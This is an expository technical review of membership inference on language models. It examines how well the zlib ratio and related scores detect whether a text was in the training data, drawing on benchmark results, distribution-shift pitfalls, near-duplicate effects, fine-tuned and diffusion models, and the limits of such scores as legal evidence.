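A near-chance AUC for single copies could mean that one exposure leaves no trace, or that the score can't detect it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) could distinguish between these explanations in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B. The model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the training data and their exact order. The researchers inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip, and kept everything else the same. The institute's own model shows what the likelihoods would have been without the insertions.

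A single exposure measurably raises a document's likelihood. Among 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted document gained more likelihood than its partner in 85.4% of cases. The average advantage was 0.022 per token, in the same units as the loss. Yet the zlib ratio had an AUC of only 0.517 on these documents, about the same as loss at 0.519.

For a text with a loss of 3.0, a reduction of 0.022 lowers the ratio by 0.7%. Ordinary texts differ from one another by much more than that, and dividing by compressed size removes only a small part of the difference. Using the institute's model as a reference removed nearly all of it and raised the AUC to 0.767, but a reference that good isn't available outside such an experiment.

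Even this ideal comparison identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, 79% of flagged documents would be members if members made up half the candidates, 17% if they made up 5%, and 0.8% if they made up 0.2%.

Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers several times. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 per token for one copy to 0.159 for eight and 0.726 for 32. For a text with a loss of 3.0, a reduction of 0.726 would lower the ratio by about a quarter, enough for the text to start standing out without a reference. This fits the Hubble results, where the ratio began to work between a few copies and a few dozen.

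With the ideal reference, the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate was 6% for one copy, 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These are rough estimates from about 100 pairs per repeat count, and they show what a much better method than the zlib ratio could do.

A proportional fall in loss may also help explain why the probability of generating a passage rises so steeply with repetition, since each reduction in loss of a given size multiplies that probability by the same factor.

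### Near-duplicates

All these counts refer to exact copies, but a news story can appear on dozens of websites with small changes. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the training data contains close variants of a text but not the text itself. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news articles many times, with and without particular articles and their variants.

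The main test was LiRA, which compares a text's loss with its losses in models that did and did not train on it. The threshold was set using models that had trained on neither the text nor its variants, and should have wrongly flagged 1% of absent texts. When variants were in the training data, the test flagged 99.7% of absent texts as members. Plain loss, with one threshold for all texts and a nominal error rate of 5%, flagged 88%, but only 1.2% of texts that had no variants. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original raised the rate only to 10%.

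Liu and colleagues did not test the zlib ratio, but their main result should also apply to it. LiRA compares a text's loss only with other losses on the same text, so dividing them all by the text's compressed size would not change the classification. If one threshold were used for all texts, the error rate could differ from the 88% for plain loss, but variants of a text would still lower its ratio.

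Ordinary deduplication did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed variants that shared at least 80% of their five-token sequences with another text, then retrained the model. This procedure keeps less similar variants, and the plain loss test still wrongly flagged 92% to 99% of the texts that had them, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

The exact text left some evidence of its own, with an AUC of 0.75 for detecting it when its variants were also present. The AUC for detecting the variants when the exact text was absent was 0.98. These models memorized single exposures unusually well, so the error rates in ordinary pretraining are probably lower. But Banaei and colleagues found a related effect in ordinary pretraining. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.042 per token when the model trained on other arXiv papers, nearly twice the additional effect of including a paper once. A low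 ratio is therefore much better evidence of repeated exposure to a text or its close variants than of a single exposure to a particular document.

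## How well the ratio separates members from non-members

Papers that propose a new membership inference method usually include the zlib ratio among their baselines, because computing it takes only one pass through the model to get the token probabilities and one call to a compression library. Most alternatives need more, such as a second model for a reference model score or a choice of k for Min-K%. The neighborhood attack compares a text's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies, so it needs another model to write the copies. Duan and colleagues also recommend testing some baselines that correct for a text's difficulty, as the ratio does, and some that don't, because comparing them can expose a flaw in the test.

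The usual flaw in tests of the ratio is how the non-members are chosen. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues trained the models themselves, so they could choose at random which texts went into the training data. Most researchers work with a model that has already been trained and have to find non-members some other way.

### The MIMIR benchmark

Duan and colleagues used the Pythia models, whose training data is the Pile, a public collection of text and code. They took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. Their MIMIR benchmark contains 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of seven kinds of text. The table gives the AUC values for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

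| Text | zlib | Loss | Min-K% | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.524 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
| arXiv | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| General web pages | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.582 |
| Hacker News | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.565 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.481 | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.512 |
| GitHub | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.559 |

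The ratio's AUC lies between 0.481 and 0.524 on the six datasets other than GitHub. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.013, so none of these results differs clearly from guessing.

The ratio was the best of the scores on GitHub, where it identified 17.4% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.7% on Wikipedia. Duan and colleagues suspect that this result comes from their own filter, not from code being easier to detect. To keep training text out of the non-members, they had discarded any test document if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences also occurred in the training data. Code is full of copyright notices, standard function definitions and HTML tags, so this rule removed a lot of ordinary code and kept unusual files. One of the remaining "GitHub" non-members is a news story in Burmese. A model will predict such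 unusual files badly, which makes the members look memorized by comparison.

Duan and colleagues then made the filter stricter, keeping only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data. The ratio's AUC on GitHub rose from 0.690 to 0.908. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the choice of non-members. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, should memorize far less than the 12-billion-parameter model, yet the ratio had an AUC of 0.648 on its GitHub texts. This also suggests that the choice of non-members affects the AUC.

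### Newer non-members

The GitHub result is an example of distribution shift, a difference between members and non-members that is unrelated to training. Dates are a more common cause. When researchers don't know what a model trained on, they often choose non-members written after its training data was collected. But newer texts also mention new people, events and products, which would make these texts harder to predict whether or not the model had trained on the older ones.

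Duan and colleagues measured this effect on Wikipedia. They kept members from before March 2020 and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table compares the result with the effect of the stricter filter. Each cell gives the AUC before and after changing the non-members.

| New non-members | zlib | Loss | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, newer articles | 0.524 → 0.607 | 0.516 → 0.680 | 0.579 → 0.796 |
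| Wikipedia, stricter filter | 0.524 → 0.631 | 0.516 → 0.666 | 0.579 → 0.677 |
| PubMed Central, stricter filter | 0.506 → 0.772 | 0.506 → 0.780 | 0.559 → 0.595 |
| GitHub, stricter filter | 0.690 → 0.908 | 0.678 → 0.878 | 0.559 → 0.615 |

The newer articles raised the AUC of plain loss to 0.680 but raised the ratio's AUC only to 0.607. Duan and colleagues suggest that correcting for difficulty cancels part of a shift, because the ratio changes less than the loss if the non-members are harder both for the model to predict and for the compressor to compress.

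This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. zlib compresses a new politician's name about as well as an old one's, so compressed size leaves out much of what makes a recent article hard for a language model to predict. The protection is also unreliable, since on PubMed Central and GitHub the stricter filter raised the ratio's AUC about as much as that of plain loss. The filter barely changed the reference model's AUC on those two sources, but the newer articles had the largest effect on it. Duan and colleagues think this is because the reference model's training data included more recent Wikipedia text, which made the new articles easier for it than for Pythia.

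Distribution shift also makes thresholds misleading. Duan and colleagues set a threshold for the ratio that flagged 1% of the newer articles, but the same threshold flagged 7.9% of the original Wikipedia non-members. Someone who chose a threshold this way would wrongly flag non-members about eight times as often as expected.

### What a classifier can tell without the model

A blind baseline is a classifier that labels texts as members or non-members without access to the model. If it does better than guessing, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to memorization. Its performance shows how much of a benchmark result could come from the texts alone.

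In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built blind classifiers, which use the text but not the model, for eight published benchmarks and beat the best reported attack on every one. In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. The best reported attack identified 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate. A rule that looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that used only the words identified 94.7%. On the newer Wikipedia articles from Duan and colleagues' test, the blind classifier's AUC was 0.799, slightly above the reference model's 0.796 and far above the zlib ratio's 0.607.

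Choosing texts from almost the same date doesn't fully remove clues to when they were written. One benchmark compares arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a file name associated with a conference deadline that month. Picking out February papers was harder, but a few words still identified 2.7% of them at a 1% false positive rate, while the best membership inference attack identified 2.5%.

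The comparison is a little unfair to the attacks, because the blind word classifiers learned from labeled members and non-members, while the zlib ratio uses no labels. An attack that scores lower than these classifiers may still detect some memorization. But we can't tell from the benchmark whether it does, so a high AUC for the ratio on WikiMIA is very weak evidence that it works.

### CheckMIABench: splitting the data at a checkpoint

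*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these shifts by taking both groups from the training data. Developers shuffle their data before training, and some publish the order along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the texts the model has already trained on are members and the texts still to come are non-members. Because the order is random, the two groups should not differ in date, topic or style.

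This also avoids a subtler flaw that Wang and colleagues see in MIMIR, which removed duplicates from the non-members only by comparing them with the training data. If two rare documents are near-copies, deduplication keeps only one when both are in the training set, but keeps both when they are non-members. The two sets therefore have slightly different mixtures of text. Removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it prevents this.

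For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint after 97,000 steps, shortly before the end of the first pass through the training data. They first trained several blind classifiers on the texts and got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the split appears to be clean. They then tested the zlib ratio on five models.

| Model | AUC of the zlib ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.499 | 0.013 |
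| Pythia 160M | 0.499 | 0.013 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.499 | 0.013 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 | 0.013 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.499 | 0.013 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.499 | 0.013 |

The last row comes from a similar test on OLMo. On Pythia, none of the other methods scored significantly better than guessing either. The highest score on OLMo was 0.521, for the method of Xie and colleagues, which is less than two standard errors above 0.5.

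At a 1% false positive rate, the ratio identified 1.6% of members for every Pythia model and 1.9% for OLMo. The small excess over 1% is probably due to chance. One of the blind classifiers reached 1.5% on the Pythia texts, and the ratio's result didn't rise between the 70-million and 2.8-billion-parameter models, although larger models memorize more.

CheckMIABench is the best available test of the ratio on ordinary pretraining data, but its sample of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members is too small to reliably distinguish chance (an AUC of 0.5) from the 0.517 that Banaei and colleagues measured after a single exposure. Wang and colleagues also point out that some kinds of text, such as code, could be easier to detect than average. The benchmark's method works only for models with public training data, training order and checkpoints, so it can't measure the ratio's accuracy on commercial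 models.

Some attacks that use much more compute do find a signal in pretraining data. Wang and colleagues cite *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, in which attacks succeed using many reference models. Wang and colleagues did not test this method on their benchmark because pretraining the reference models would have taken too much compute. These models probably help in the same way as the near-ideal reference that Banaei and colleagues used.

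### Fine-tuned models

Detection is easier after fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often in several passes. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on several datasets. On six of them, all synthetic text, the zlib ratio had AUCs of 0.562 to 0.606. A blind classifier scored between 0.493 and 0.502, so the ratio was detecting a real effect of training. The ratio's AUC was also higher than that of plain loss on all six, by 0.009 to 0.016.

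The zlib ratio identified only 1.5% to 2.4% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Dividing the fine-tuned model's loss by the original model's loss worked much better, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79. The original model is an almost ideal reference because it differs only by the fine-tuning, and it is often public.

Even this comparison is noisy, because fine-tuning makes all similar text easier to predict. On one dataset, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 per token for members and 0.331 for non-members. The largest reductions were mostly on common subject-area terms, which appear in both groups. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the two models over many short windows of text and count how often the fine-tuned model does better, so that a few large reductions can't dominate the score. On the first three datasets they report, this method had AUCs of 0.808 to 0.854 and identified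 15% to 19% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

The ratio performed worse on a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on six kinds of text from MIMIR. The ratio's AUC was between 0.486 and 0.495 on five and 0.561 on GitHub, where a blind classifier reached 0.656.

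Membership is hard to detect in a diffusion model partly because the model's loss on a text depends on which tokens are hidden. In a test on arXiv papers, changing the hidden tokens altered the measured effect of fine-tuning more than membership did. The paper's attack hides many sets of tokens and compares the fine-tuned model with the original each time. It scored 0.850 on arXiv and 0.876 on GitHub. The arXiv result is more convincing because the blind classifier scored only 0.519 there.

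### Could a low ratio prove that a developer used a text?

A publisher might present a very low ratio for one of its articles in court as proof that a developer trained on the article. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how the developer could discredit this evidence by showing how often the method wrongly flags texts that merely resemble a training text, as in the near-duplicate experiments of Liu and colleagues.

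Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue more generally, in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, that a low score is convincing evidence only if the publisher can show that it would be unlikely had the developer not used the article. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model many times without the article and count how often the score comes out that low. An outsider can't do this because the training data is secret and each training run is very expensive.

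Testing the existing model on other articles is not a substitute, even if they are certain to be non-members. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that has not trained on the disputed text has a loss of 0 or 1 on it with equal probability, and always has a loss of 1 on other non-members. A threshold of 0.5 never flags the other non-members, so the false positive rate appears to be zero, but the rate for the disputed text is 50%.

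Comparable articles are also hard to find. Articles published after training ended reintroduce distribution shift. Articles from just before and just after the end of data collection are more alike, but we can learn little from them about older articles. The developer may also have copied the publisher's website months before collection ended, in which case even the earlier group may be missing from the training data.

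Unpublished drafts of the same article are a flawed comparison, because publication affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have picked Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because its training data includes reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites about Harry Potter. Dividing by compressed size would not correct for this, since the two versions compress to almost the same size.

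A low ratio can still be a reason to investigate, but this argument means that nobody can attach a reliable error rate to it, which is a serious weakness in an accusation against a particular company.

### Stronger kinds of evidence

A publisher who plans ahead can solve the problem by hiding a random nine-digit number in an article's web page and later comparing the model's loss on that number with its loss on other nine-digit numbers. If the model never trained on the hidden number, that number is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it lands in the lowest 1% is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only if the publisher chose the number at random and the number influenced nothing else in the training data. As with the phone numbers, using the ratio instead of the loss would add little.

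However, the method can fail to detect training because it works only if the model has memorized the number. The results for repeated texts suggest that a marker on one page would often leave a trace too weak to detect. Watermarking spreads the random signal over more text by subtly favoring certain words, and Zhang and colleagues report that it can work when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

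Testing a whole dataset is another way to strengthen a weak signal. An AUC of 0.517 is useless for one article, but averaging over thousands could reveal a difference that small. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this AUC means that the two averages differ by about 0.06 standard deviations, and about 5,000 texts on each side would put the difference three standard errors from zero. But a slight difference in style between the two sets could shift the averages just as much, and more texts would only make that shift look more significant. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to Maini and colleagues' proposal to use authors' drafts as the comparison texts, since finished articles differ from drafts in quality and structure.

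Verbatim extraction does not require comparison texts. If a model continues the opening of a news article with the exact next 50 words, coincidence is very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a false positive as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Reproducing a long and unusual passage is therefore strong evidence that the model was trained on it, though it might not show whether the training copy came from the publisher's website or elsewhere.

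The zlib ratio can help earlier, as it did in the GPT-2 experiment, to select which outputs to check for copying. Zhang and colleagues accept this use because a false positive at that stage only wastes some of the checker's time.

### Checking whether a model has forgotten a text

Researchers also use membership scores to test unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular texts from a trained model. Das and colleagues describe this use as common but warn that existing membership inference attacks are not reliable enough for it.

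An AUC of 0.5 after unlearning is evidence that unlearning worked only if the zlib ratio could detect the texts beforehand. The ratio can detect texts that were repeated many times in pretraining, but for texts that occurred once, the AUC was probably close to 0.5 even before unlearning.

A better test, feasible for small models, compares the model with one trained from scratch without the texts. If unlearning worked, the two models should have similar losses on the removed texts. As with LiRA, dividing the losses by compressed size would not change the comparison for any one text.
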